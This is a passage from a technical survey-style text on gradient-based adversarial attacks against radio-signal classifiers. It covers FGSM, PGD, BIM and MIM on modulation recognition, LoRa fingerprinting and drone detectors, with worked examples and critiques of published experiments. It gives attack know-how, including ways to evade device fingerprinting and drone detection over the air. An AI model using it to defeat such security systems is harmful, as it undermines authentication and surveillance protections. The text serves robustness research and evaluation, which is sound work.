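Flowers and colleagues attacked a version of VT-CNN2 with longer filters, trained on RML2016.10a, by adding perturbations directly to its input. At a PSR of −10 dB, non-targeted FGSM pushed accuracy below that of random guessing, which is 9.1% for 11 classes. Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger to lower accuracy as much. Even at a PSR of −30 dB, FGSM lowered accuracy more than Gaussian noise did.

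The code library *rfml* (Flowers and Headley, 2019), whose FGSM function takes a power ratio instead of ε, includes a similar test. On signals at an SNR of 18 dB, an attack at a PSR of −10 dB cut accuracy from 83.1% to 9.2%. According to the library's documentation, the test script probably evaluates the network partly on its own training data, so the results are more useful for checking an implementation than as measurements.

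The linear approximation explains why noise is so much weaker than FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed vector is zero, so the changes noise makes to the loss largely cancel. FGSM chooses the sign of each entry so that the changes add up. For 256 gradient entries that follow a bell curve, FGSM's predicted effect is about 13 times the typical effect of noise with the same power, equivalent to a gap of 22 dB. The measured gap is only 8 dB, probably because a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power is too large for the linear approximation to hold.

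The same reasoning suggests that longer inputs are easier to attack. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, FGSM changes it by εmn, which grows with n even though no single value changes by more than ε. Flowers and colleagues compared their ε of 0.079 with the 0.007 that was enough for the panda photograph, which equals the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The image network took at least 196,608 numbers as input, and theirs took 256. The tasks and scaling differ too much for a direct comparison, so they used radio signals to test the effect of input length.

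One experiment used three copies of the network, trained on simulated signals of five modulation schemes with inputs of 128, 256 and 512 complex samples. Without an attack, the 512-sample network was the most accurate. Once the PSR rose above −55 dB, where ε is only about 0.00044, the 256-sample network became the most accurate. Above −15 dB the order was completely reversed, with the 128-sample network first. Lengthening the input to gain accuracy also gives the attacker more values to change. The experiment doesn't entirely isolate the effect of length, because networks with longer inputs also have more weights in their first fully connected layer.

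An FGSM perturbation is also easy to recognise when seen alone. Every value is +ε or −ε, so the waveform jumps between two levels and looks like a row of boxes. In Flowers and colleagues' BPSK example, the boxes are hard to see in the I values, which carry the message, but plain in the Q values. The changes stood out most around the symbol positions, every eight samples, and Flowers and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned some notion of symbol timing. Zhang and colleagues found that clean RML2016.10a signals had most of their energy at low frequencies, while FGSM perturbations spread across the band.

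A stronger perturbation does not always make the attack more effective. In the earlier QAM16 example, the strongest perturbations nearly restored the correct label. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean signal, so a larger ε only moves the signal farther in the same direction, and the changes in the logits can reverse along the way. Flowers and colleagues conclude that the best strength depends on the source modulation, and an attacker who always uses the largest allowed perturbation can do worse than one who uses a smaller one.

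### Searching for the cheapest step

Sadeghi and Larsson address this with their Algorithm 1. They object that FGM always goes to the edge of its budget and that it tries only one direction. Their algorithm tries a targeted FGM direction for every class and looks for the smallest step that works:

1. For each class c, compute the gradient of the loss on c and scale it to length one.
2. Start with a range of step lengths from zero to the largest allowed, p_max.
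3. Step against the gradient by the midpoint of the range. If the label is still correct, keep the upper half of the range; if it is wrong, keep the lower half.
4. Repeat step 3 until the range is narrower than a chosen tolerance, and record its upper end.
5. After all the classes, keep the one with the shortest recorded step and use that perturbation.

If p_max is 0.8, for example, the first test is at 0.4. If the classifier gets the label wrong there, the next test is at 0.2, and if it gets the label right at 0.2, the next is at 0.3. Ten halvings locate the threshold to within a thousandth of p_max. With 11 classes, this takes about 110 label checks and 11 gradients, compared with a single gradient for FGSM.

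The attack is non-targeted, even though each direction targets a particular label, because the test in step 3 accepts any wrong label. A step toward AM-DSB therefore succeeds even if the network outputs QPSK. To reach one chosen label, an attacker would keep only that label's direction and change the test to require that label.

The search has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that once the label becomes wrong along a line, it stays wrong. If a long step brings the correct label back, as nearly happened in the QAM16 example, the search discards the half of the range that contains the successful shorter steps. Second, if no direction works, every recorded length stays at p_max and the algorithm returns a full-strength perturbation that may well fail, so a careful implementation checks the final label.

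Algorithm 1 produced the result mentioned earlier, in which VT-CNN2 misclassified every signal at a PNR of 0 dB. Accuracy also fell considerably when the perturbation had a tenth of the noise's power or less. A fixed PNR is a stricter limit at high SNR. At a PNR of 0 dB, the perturbation can have as much power as the signal when the SNR is 0 dB, but only about a sixtieth of the signal's power when the SNR is 18 dB. The result therefore cannot be compared directly with Flowers and colleagues' figure at a fixed PSR.

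In *Golden Ratio Search*, Sadhukhan, Shankar and Kalyani (2024) changed the algorithm to test each range at 61.8% of its width instead of at the midpoint. They compared the two searches on RML2018.01a, a later dataset with 24 modulation schemes and 1,024 complex samples per example, at an SNR of 10 dB. They also ran FGSM with ε = 0.05.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Under Algorithm 1 | Under golden-ratio search | Time per batch, Algorithm 1 | Time per batch, golden-ratio |
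|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 32.2% | 23.6% | 23.4% | 8.4 s | 7.0 s |
| MCNet | 17.9% | 13.2% | 13.0% | 13.2 s | 11.0 s |
| LResNet | 33.2% | 24.1% | 24.0% | 9.4 s | 7.4 s |
| RBLResNet | 49.9% | 47.5% | 46.9% | 14.9 s | 13.2 s |
| RMLResNet | 45.4% | 28.1% | 28.0% | 9.9 s | 8.6 s |

Searching over directions and step lengths left accuracy 2 to 17 percentage points lower than FGSM did on all five networks. It also took far longer than FGSM, which needed less than a tenth of a second per batch. Using the golden ratio made almost no difference to accuracy but cut the search time by 12 to 21%.

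The saving probably comes from the many directions that fail. When a test leaves the label correct, the golden-ratio split discards 62% of the range instead of half, so a direction that never succeeds needs about 28% fewer tests. A direction that succeeds at every test needs about 44% more. The method is faster when most classes cannot be reached within the budget, which is plausible with 24 classes and a small p_max, but it would be slower against a classifier that is easy to fool.

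The budgets in this comparison may not be equal. Sadhukhan and colleagues scale the gradient by its L2 norm and describe p_max, which they set to 0.05, as a limit on the perturbation's norm. That would keep every change below 0.05. On RMLResNet, however, the largest change averaged 3.68% of the signal's peak value under the golden-ratio search and 3.58% under FGSM, where every change is 0.05. The program must have scaled the perturbation differently from the printed algorithm. This probably gave the search at most a slight advantage in power, because FGSM changes every value by the maximum amount, and a perturbation along the gradient with a similar peak has less power overall.

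## Projected gradient descent on a signal

PGD replaces FGSM's single step with many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats both methods as ways to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most.

### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps K, and then proceeds as follows:

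1. Set x′ equal to the clean signal x. As an option, add a random number between −ε and ε to each I and Q value.
2. Run x′ through the network and compute the gradient of the loss on the true label at x′, the current point.
3. Raise each value by α if its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by α if the entry is negative.
4. Compare each value with its clean value in x. If they differ by more than ε, move the value back until they differ by exactly ε.
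5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.

If Π stands for the correction in step 4, which is the projection, each pass through the loop is

x′ₖ₊₁ = Π(x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x′ₖ, y)))

The targeted attack uses the chosen label t and a minus sign:

x′ₖ₊₁ = Π(x′ₖ − α · sign(∇ₓL(x′ₖ, t)))

Projected gradient descent lowers the loss only in its targeted version. The non-targeted version raises the loss, which Mądry and colleagues describe as descent on the negative loss. *Conformal Shield* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) gives the non-targeted formula for modulation classifiers, with a random start and the gradient taken at the current point.

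Each step projects onto the ε-ball centered on the clean signal. If the ball were centered on the previous point instead, the perturbation could grow by α at every step without limit. FGSM is the special case of PGD with K = 1, α = ε and no random start.

PGD with K steps requires K forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one for FGSM, so a 40-step attack takes about 40 times as long. The steps for a single signal must run in sequence because each gradient depends on the result of the previous step, but an attacker can process many signals in parallel.

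### A loss that curves

An invented example with one I value and one Q value shows what the extra gradients achieve. Suppose there are two classes, the budget is ε = 0.1, and the loss on the true label depends on the two changes, v_I and v_Q, as follows:

L = 0.5 + 2v_I + 2v_Q − 25v_Q²

With two classes, the label changes when the loss passes log 2, or about 0.693. The gradient is (2, 2 − 50v_Q), so raising the I value always helps the attacker, but raising the Q value helps only until v_Q reaches 0.04.

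Both gradient entries are positive at the clean signal, so FGSM raises I and Q by 0.1 each. The loss rises only to 0.650, and the label stays correct. The large change to Q weakened the attack. With v_I = 0.1 and v_Q = 0, the loss would have been 0.700 and the attack would have succeeded.

PGD with α = 0.025 and no random start takes this path:

| Step | Gradient before the step | v_I | v_Q | Loss after the step |
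|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.584 |
| 2 | (2, 0.75) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.638 |
| 3 | (2, −0.5) | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.684 |
| 4 | (2, 0.75) | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.738 |
| 5 | (2, −0.5) | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.734 |

The label changes at the fourth step. At the fifth, v_I would reach 0.125, but the projection returns it to 0.1. From the second step on, v_Q alternates between 0.025 and 0.05 because steps of 0.025 cannot land on the best value, 0.04. The loss falls slightly at the last step, so it is safer to keep the visited point with the highest loss.

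After only two steps, however, the loss was 0.638, lower than FGSM's 0.650. An iterated attack that stops before using its full perturbation budget can be less effective than a single large step.

The example also shows that perturbations with the same ε can differ in power. FGSM changed both values by the full 0.1. After four steps, PGD had changed one by 0.1 and the other by only 0.05, so its perturbation had about 2 dB less power. FGSM therefore tends to have more power when the attacks are compared at equal ε, and comparing them at equal PSR removes this advantage.

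### Two projections

Step 4 of the algorithm limits ‖v‖∞ by clipping each value separately. An attacker with a limit on total power needs a different projection, which shrinks the whole perturbation. If v is the perturbation after a step and ρ is the largest ‖v‖₂ allowed, the rule is

if ‖v‖₂ > ρ, replace v with v · ρ / ‖v‖₂

The usual step for this limit is also different. It follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, as in FGM:

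v + α · g / ‖g‖₂

Suppose a step leaves the perturbation at (0.012, −0.004, 0.015, −0.006). Clipping at ε = 0.010 gives (0.010, −0.004, 0.010, −0.006). Limiting the perturbation's length to ρ = 0.020 instead allows the same power as four changes of 0.010. The length here is 0.0205, so rescaling multiplies every entry by about 0.975 and gives (0.0117, −0.0039, 0.0146, −0.0058). Rescaling preserves the perturbation's direction, while clipping changes it by reducing only the largest entries.

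The second projection suits radio better when the attacker is a transmitter with limited power. It also makes the PSR easy to set, since

ρ = ‖x‖₂ · 10^(PSR/20)

For an example with unit energy, a PSR of −20 dB means ρ = 0.1.

Bao and colleagues chose clipping for their attacks on power amplifiers because it limits the change at every sampling point, which preserves the outline of the waveform. They say that attacks with an L2 limit produce more obvious abnormal changes. This matters if someone inspects the waveform, but ε still does not measure transmitted power.

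Attack code written for images may also clip values to the pixel range. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a version that keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. I/Q values can be negative, so a lower limit of zero would erase the negative half of the waveform. The attacker should remove such limits or set them to the receiver's actual range.

### BIM and MIM

BIM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), is the algorithm above without the random start. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences by Carlini and colleagues, calls BIM and PGD nearly identical and advises against counting them as two attacks. In CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, one class runs both methods, with the random start on for PGD and off for BIM.

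Some papers define iterated FGSM with a step size of ε/K. As *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out, K such steps cannot leave the allowed set, so they need no clipping. PGD needs clipping because it may start away from the clean signal and its step size can be chosen freely.

The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds a memory of earlier gradients. Dong and colleagues proposed it in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) to steady the direction of the steps and to escape poor local maxima, points where the loss is higher than nearby but well below the best available. MIM keeps a running total, m, of gradients scaled by their L1 norms:

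mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + ∇ₓL(x′ₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x′ₖ, y)‖₁

x′ₖ₊₁ = x′ₖ + (ε/K) · sign(mₖ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. With μ = 0, MIM becomes iterated FGSM. As before, the targeted version uses the target label and reverses the sign of the step.

Momentum can also carry a value too far. In the invented example, MIM with μ = 1 raises both values at each of its four steps. The Q gradient turns negative before the third step, but the gradients accumulated over the first two steps keep the total positive. The attack ends at v_I = v_Q = 0.1, where FGSM ended, and fails.

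In tests on signals, none of BIM, PGD and MIM has been consistently the strongest. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition*, tested non-targeted versions of all three on VT-CNN2 with RML2016.10a. With full knowledge of the network, MIM was slightly ahead at an SNR of 10 dB, and BIM was ahead at −8 dB. Bao and colleagues found PGD the strongest of the three against their amplifier classifier. The settings used may explain these differences as much as the methods do.

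The closer fit from iteration can also make a perturbation more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed the prints. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), images made with FGSM remained adversarial most often, and those made with a targeted version of BIM that aims at the least likely class did so least often.

### Steps, restarts and the loss

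At a minimum, the steps must be able to cover the budget ε. After K steps of size α, a value can have moved at most Kα, so an attack from the clean signal needs Kα ≥ ε. With a random start, a value may begin at −ε from its clean value and need to reach +ε, so the attack needs Kα ≥ 2ε. In the invented example, three steps of 0.025 could move the I value by only 0.075, and the label did not change.

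Mądry and colleagues used K = 40 steps of size α = 0.01 for handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, so Kα was about 1.3 times ε. For colour photographs with ε = 8, they used steps of size 2, taking 7 in training and 20 in testing, so Kα was 1.75 times ε in training and 5 times ε in testing. A researcher who moves to radio data with a much smaller ε has to change α or K to match. CleverHans checks that α is no larger than ε, but not that Kα is at least ε.

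An attack needs at least enough steps to reach the edge of the budget. To check whether it needs more, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the number to see whether success still rises. The number of steps needed is generally proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. On common image datasets, attacks with full knowledge of the network usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but the paper cites one case that needed a million.

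A smaller step is not always better. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on image networks trained to resist attacks, using seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the highest they could find. Their variant, Auto-PGD, changes the step size during the run and reached a higher loss.

Restarts give the attack several chances. The attacker runs PGD from different random points and keeps the best result for each signal. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of steps and restarts on a digit classifier that they had trained to withstand PGD, whose accuracy on clean images was 98.8%:

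| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The gain from 2,000 gradients looks modest, but this network was unusually robust. When the network was trained ordinarily, FGSM alone reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so an iterated attack could add little. Extra steps and restarts matter most when the classifier is robust or the perturbation budget is small.

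In a separate test, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were similar and had no extreme outliers. They take this as evidence that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from images and doesn't guarantee the same result for a network that classifies I/Q samples.

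The choice of loss can matter more than the number of steps. When rounding makes the cross-entropy gradient exactly zero, PGD without a random start never moves, but a loss built on logit differences still works. The choice has less effect when the gradient does not vanish. On the same digit classifier, 40 steps with a logit-difference loss left an accuracy of 94.0%, compared with 93.2% for cross-entropy and 92.7% for a targeted loss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests trying both targeted and non-targeted attacks.

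### Eight amplifiers and an unexpected winner

Non-targeted tests by Bao and colleagues show how much the settings can affect a comparison of attacks. They attacked their classifier of eight power amplifiers with FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM at SNRs of 0 and 15 dB, limiting how much each value could change.

The first test used a fixed α of 0.0004 and increasing values of ε. At 0 dB, the iterated attacks lowered accuracy more than FGSM while ε was small, but FGSM lowered it more once ε exceeded about 0.003. The second test used values of α from 0.0001 to 0.0005. Larger steps lowered accuracy further, and with smaller steps the accuracy stopped falling at a smaller ε. For PGD at 15 dB, the final accuracies with the largest and smallest steps differed by about 5%. At both SNRs, FGSM eventually lowered accuracy more than all three iterated attacks as ε increased.

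This result should not occur if the iterated attacks work properly, because FGSM's perturbation lies inside the set that PGD searches, and the best perturbation in that set has at least as high a loss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes comparing iterated attacks with single-step attacks among its basic checks, because an iterated attack that does worse is often incorrect.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues found one exception when they attacked an image network whose training on single-step attacks had made its gradients misleading. A single step from a random starting point did more damage than a two-step attack. Bao and colleagues do not describe training their amplifier classifier this way.

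They attribute this to noise, arguing that at a low SNR it disturbs the gradient and therefore every iteration, whereas FGSM needs only the first gradient. This is not fully convincing, because the noise is already part of the recorded signal when the attack begins and does not change between steps. Both methods compute exact gradients for that same noisy signal. Noise could still place the signal where the loss curves more sharply, but curvature usually favours small steps. The explanation also does not account for FGSM overtaking the other attacks at 15 dB.

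Another possibility is that the steps were too short to use the whole budget. Once ε exceeds Kα, raising it further doesn't change BIM's perturbation, so the accuracy curve flattens. FGSM uses the whole of ε, so it keeps getting stronger as ε grows. Smaller steps would make BIM's curve flatten at a smaller ε, as Bao and colleagues observed.

This alternative is an inference, because they do not state the number of iterations. They used CleverHans and cite version 2.1.0. The documentation in CleverHans' *attacks module* gives defaults of 10 steps for BIM and MIM and 40 for PGD. If Bao and colleagues kept those defaults, the largest possible movement from the starting point was:

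| Step size α | BIM and MIM, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

With α = 0.0004, BIM and MIM would move each value by at most 0.004, and by less if its gradient changed sign along the way. It is therefore plausible that FGSM overtakes them near 0.003.

PGD did not fall behind at a budget of 0.003 because it moved too little, since forty steps of 0.0004 could cover that budget five times over. A later version of CleverHans uses 10 steps by default for PGD too, which would give it the same number as BIM and MIM. But PGD was the strongest of the three iterated attacks, as might be expected if it took more steps than the other two.

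The experiment is weak evidence that one step works better than many on noisy signals, largely because the iteration count is missing. A better test would scale α with ε, for example with α = 2.5ε/K, and then double K. If FGSM still outperformed PGD at large budgets, short steps could not be the cause.

### Errors in printed versions

Published descriptions of PGD sometimes differ from the attack that the researchers ran. Ma and colleagues print this non-targeted loop for their attack on LoRa fingerprinting, starting from the clean signal:

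x′ₖ = Clip_{x,α}(x′ₖ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

As written, the loop computes the gradient at the clean signal x, so the gradient is the same at every step. The clip limits every value to within α of x, although the budget is ε. The first step moves each value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign. Each later step moves it by another α in the same direction, and the clip undoes the move. The loop is therefore equivalent to a single FGSM step of size α, whatever K is. In the invented example, it would stop at a loss of 0.584.

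Both errors need to be corrected. If the loop clips at ε but still computes the gradient at x, the steps all go in the same direction and end at FGSM's result. Computing the gradient at x′ₖ₋₁ while still clipping at α gives an iterated attack, but one that limits the perturbation to α instead of ε. The accompanying text also describes a random start, which the loop lacks.

*White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, an earlier conference paper by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), contains the same loop. The experiments in both papers were based on the attacks in CleverHans 3.1.0, whose PGD code computes the gradient at the current point and clips to ε. The measured success rates for PGD and FGSM also differ, although the loop as printed would produce the same perturbations as FGSM at equal PSR. The error is therefore probably confined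 to the printed pseudocode. The 2023 paper gives neither K nor α, so a reader cannot check whether its PGD attack had converged.

The misplaced x may come from Mądry and colleagues' formula, which also writes the gradient at x instead of at the current point. Bao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues make a different error in their formulas for BIM, using one symbol for both the step size and the budget. Taken literally, this makes every step as large as the whole budget. In the invented example, such an attack would alternate between losses of 0.650 and 0.700, so its success would depend on whether K was odd or even.

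Anyone writing PGD from scratch can check the code against FGSM. With K = 1, α = ε and no random start, PGD and FGSM should give the same perturbation. With several steps and a smaller α, PGD should usually give a different perturbation and a higher loss.

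## Raw I/Q, spectra and spectrograms: what is being perturbed

FGSM and PGD change the network's input. Many receivers compute this input from the I/Q samples, as amplitudes and phases, Fourier coefficients or a spectrogram, which shows how the power at each frequency changes over time. *Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa Using Spectrogram and CNN* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2021) compared I/Q samples, Fourier coefficients and spectrograms on 20 LoRa devices. Spectrograms gave the highest accuracy, 97.61%.

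When the network's input is u = T(x), where T is the conversion, the attacker can perturb either u or x. To perturb u, the attacker uses the gradient ∇ᵤL and the earlier formulas with u in place of x, but the altered u may not correspond to any signal. To perturb x, the attacker needs the gradient with respect to the I/Q samples, and the altered signal then goes through T.

### What a limit on each value allows

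For raw I/Q, limiting the change in each I and Q value to ε keeps each complex sample inside a square of side 2ε centered on its clean position. Any array of I/Q values is a possible sampled signal, although a filter may later remove part of the change.

When the input is amplitude and phase, a limit on the phase change lets strong samples move farther on the I/Q plane than weak ones. With a limit of 0.1 radians, a sample of amplitude 5 can move by about 0.5, and one of amplitude 0.5 by only 0.05. If every phase changes by 0.1 radians, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is −20 dB however the data are scaled. Some perturbations produce values that a receiver never would. Lowering an amplitude of 0.02 by 0.05 makes it negative, and raising a phase of 3.1 by 0.1 gives 3.2, which is past π and which a receiver would report as −3.08.

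**Fourier coefficients.** Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, give their networks the real and imaginary parts of the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) of ℓ complex samples:

R[p] = Σ_k r[k] · exp(−j2πpk/ℓ)

The DFT is reversible, so every altered set of coefficients corresponds to exactly one signal. A limit on each coefficient restricts the change at each frequency but does little to restrict when the change occurs. For 128 samples, changing every real and imaginary part by ε typically changes each I or Q value by about 0.09ε. If the changes line up, however, they produce a single spike of size ε and leave every other sample unchanged.

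The DFT multiplies the energy of every signal by the same factor, ℓ, so the PSR is the same for the coefficients as for the I/Q samples. FGM therefore produces the same perturbation whether the attacker applies it to the coefficients or to the I/Q samples of the same network. FGSM does not, because it takes the sign of each gradient component, and the components differ between the two representations.

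### Spectrograms that no signal could produce

To make a spectrogram, the receiver cuts the signal into short windows, takes the DFT of each to get the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), and keeps only the magnitudes, usually in decibels. A limit of 1 dB per spectrogram cell allows an amplitude change of about 12%, so the absolute change in power can be much larger in strong cells than in weak ones.

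The windows usually overlap, so the columns of the spectrogram constrain one another. For example, the signal 2, 1, 1 can be split into two windows of two samples that overlap by one. The DFT of two samples is their sum and their difference, so the magnitudes are 3 and 1 in the first column and 2 and 0 in the second. If an attacker changes the second column to 0 and 0 and leaves the first alone, the last two samples must be zero. But if the middle sample is zero, the two entries in the first column must be equal, and they are 3 and 1, so no signal has this spectrogram.

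The constraint is substantial in practice. One LoRa fingerprinting system described below turns 8,192 complex samples into 63 columns of 256 complex entries, almost twice as many entries as samples. A random change to those entries would lose about half its power when converted to the nearest time-domain signal and back.

Discarding the phase also makes it hard to convert a perturbed spectrogram back into a signal. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes this conversion as impossible, because the inverse STFT needs real and imaginary parts and the image holds only magnitudes. This is true of the image alone, but an attacker who also has the clean signal can reuse its phases to get an approximate result. In audio, *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applied FGSM and BIM to spectrograms, reconstructed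 the sound and used it to attack a network that takes waveforms.

### Carrying the gradient back to the samples

An attacker can avoid impossible spectrograms by perturbing the I/Q samples and treating the conversion as extra layers of the network. The chain rule gives

∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇ᵤL

where J holds the derivative of every entry of u with respect to every I and Q value. Each step of the attack then works as follows:

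1. Convert the current I/Q samples to a spectrogram and run it through the network.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each cell of the spectrogram.
3. Carry that gradient back through the decibel scale, the magnitude and the Fourier sums.
4. Take an FGSM or PGD step on the I/Q samples, and apply the power limit there.

Step 3 accounts for the phase. If S is the complex STFT entry behind a cell, a small change to S along its own direction in the complex plane changes the decibel value at a rate of about 8.7/|S|, while a small change at right angles to S has no effect. Because the rate is very high when |S| is close to zero, nearly empty cells can dominate the gradient. Adding a small constant to the magnitude before taking the logarithm limits this.

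Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, used this approach against networks that locate and label drone transmissions in spectrograms. They argue that changes to spectrogram pixels are hard to turn into waveforms a radio can send, so they used gradient descent to optimise a single repeating I/Q waveform that would hide one type of drone while leaving the others detectable. They describe the whole conversion from I/Q to spectrogram as differentiable, but it clips decibel values to a fixed range, and cells outside that range pass back no gradient.

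When optimised with full knowledge of the detector, the waveform at a PSR of −10 dB cut average precision for the chosen drone from at least 0.90 to at most 0.08 on all five detectors. Gaussian noise at the same PSR had almost no effect. Gazit and colleagues then transmitted a waveform optimised on substitute detectors. With the drone three to seven metres from the receiver, the detectors missed between 71.5% and 100% of its signals. The attack is neither FGSM nor standard PGD, but it shows that backpropagating through a spectrogram can produce a perturbation that works over the air.

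### What blocks the gradient

Some processing steps have no useful derivative. Packet detection compares a measurement with a threshold, so a small change to the signal usually does not change the decision, and the gradient is zero. Synchronisation chooses the sample where the packet starts. The gradient can pass through the samples that the receiver keeps, but it does not capture the effect of moving the start. Attack code normally holds the start fixed, which is reasonable for weak perturbations.

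Quantisation rounds each value to the nearest level that the hardware can represent, so a change smaller than half the spacing between levels may disappear. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so attacks usually round on the forward pass and ignore the rounding on the backward pass.

Histogram images block the gradient for a similar reason. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) tests a classifier that divides the I/Q plane into 100 × 100 tiles and counts how many of 256 samples fall in each. Moving a sample changes the counts only if it crosses into another tile, in which case two counts change by one each.

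Normalisation blocks only part of the gradient. If the receiver divides the signal by its root-mean-square value, s, and g is the gradient after that division, the gradient before it is

∇ₓL = (1/s) · (g − x(x·g)/‖x‖₂²)

The subtracted term removes the part of g that would only make the whole signal stronger or weaker, a change the receiver would undo. Code that treats s as a constant omits this term and wastes some of the budget.

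### The channel-independent spectrogram

Ma and colleagues' LoRa fingerprinting attacks, in both 2023 and 2025, perturb an input several steps removed from the radio signal. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Scalable and Channel-Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa*, designed it so that a network would learn the flaws of the transmitter and not the echoes of the room. The receiver builds it in five steps:

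1. Find the start of the packet and keep only the preamble, eight identical frequency sweeps that open every packet. This stops the network from learning the device's address from the message.
2. Correct the carrier frequency offset, which drifts with temperature, and divide by the root-mean-square value.
3. Compute the STFT with windows of 256 samples, each starting 128 samples after the one before. This gives 63 columns.
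4. Divide each column, entry by entry, by the column before it.
5. Convert the magnitudes to decibels.

Step 4 removes the channel's effect. Each STFT entry is the transmitter's distorted signal at that frequency multiplied by the channel response. Neighbouring windows start only 128 microseconds apart, so the channel response is almost the same in both and cancels in their ratio.

In decibels, division becomes subtraction, so each entry is the change in level from one window to the next. A limit of ε therefore restricts how quickly the level may change, but not how far it may drift over the packet. Suppose the levels at one frequency are −10, −10, −12 and −11 dB, which makes the entries 0, −2 and +1. To raise only the middle entry, from −2 to −1, an attacker needs levels of −10, −10, −11 and −10 dB, so that window and every later one must be 1 dB stronger. If all 62 entries at one frequency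 rise by 0.3 dB, the last window must be 18.6 dB stronger relative to the first. The constraints from overlapping windows also apply.

Ma and colleagues add the perturbation directly to this spectrogram and compute the PSR from it. P_x and P_v are then averages of squared decibel differences, and three things separate their ratio from a ratio of radio powers:

- **Received power drops out.** A signal 1,000 times as strong has the same spectrogram, and so the same P_x.
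- **Weak and strong cells count equally.** Raising a cell by 1 dB takes 10,000 times as much radio power if the cell is 40 dB stronger, but adds the same amount to P_v.
- **Radio signals do not add in decibels.** Ma and colleagues describe v as the processed form of a perturbation signal. But processing the sum of two signals does not give the sum of their spectrograms, so v is not the spectrogram of anything the attacker could transmit.

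Ma and colleagues' non-targeted attacks fool most packets at a PSR of −54 dB. On I/Q samples, this would mean a perturbation with about 1/250,000 of the signal's power. But they perturbed the spectrogram, where the same PSR would mean changes of around 0.02 dB if typical entries were around 10 dB, and the radio power needed to cause those changes is unknown. They remark that a higher PSR needs more transmit power, but their measure doesn't guarantee this. Their comparisons of FGSM with PGD are still fair because both attacks use the same scale, but their PSRs can't be fairly compared with those of Flowers and colleagues, who perturbed I/Q samples. To get a comparable figure, a researcher would have to backpropagate the gradient to the I/Q samples and measure the perturbation's power there.

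### From one representation to another

An attacker may also compute a perturbation for one kind of input when the receiver uses another. Sahay and colleagues tested this in 2021 with pairs of networks, one trained on I/Q samples and the other on Fourier coefficients. They used four modulation schemes from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 18 dB, chosen because both inputs gave similar accuracy. All their attacks were non-targeted and had a limit on total power, so the attack they call "FGSM" is called FGM here.

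At a PNR of 5 dB (a PSR of about −13 dB), a single-step attack on the convolutional I/Q network cut its accuracy from about 99% to 39.1%. The same perturbation left the Fourier network at 89.5%. An attack on a Fourier network with convolutional and recurrent layers reduced that network's accuracy to 31.0% but left its I/Q counterpart at 94.3%.

A second test, on four schemes from RML2018.01a, gave less consistent protection. These are the accuracies at a PNR of 10 dB, where guessing would score 25%:

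| Network type | I/Q network, single-step attack on it | Fourier network, same perturbation | Fourier network, BIM attack on it | I/Q network, same perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 51.7% | 70.7% | 43.0% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional | 43.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 74.2% |
| Recurrent | 54.2% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 25.9% | 40.4% | 15.4% | 63.4% |

Every attack did less damage to the other network, by 7 to 48 percentage points. The change of representation may not explain all of this difference, because the two networks in each pair also had separately trained weights, and perturbations do less damage to a network they weren't computed for even when the input is the same. A fairer test would include a second I/Q network of the same design, trained from a different starting point.

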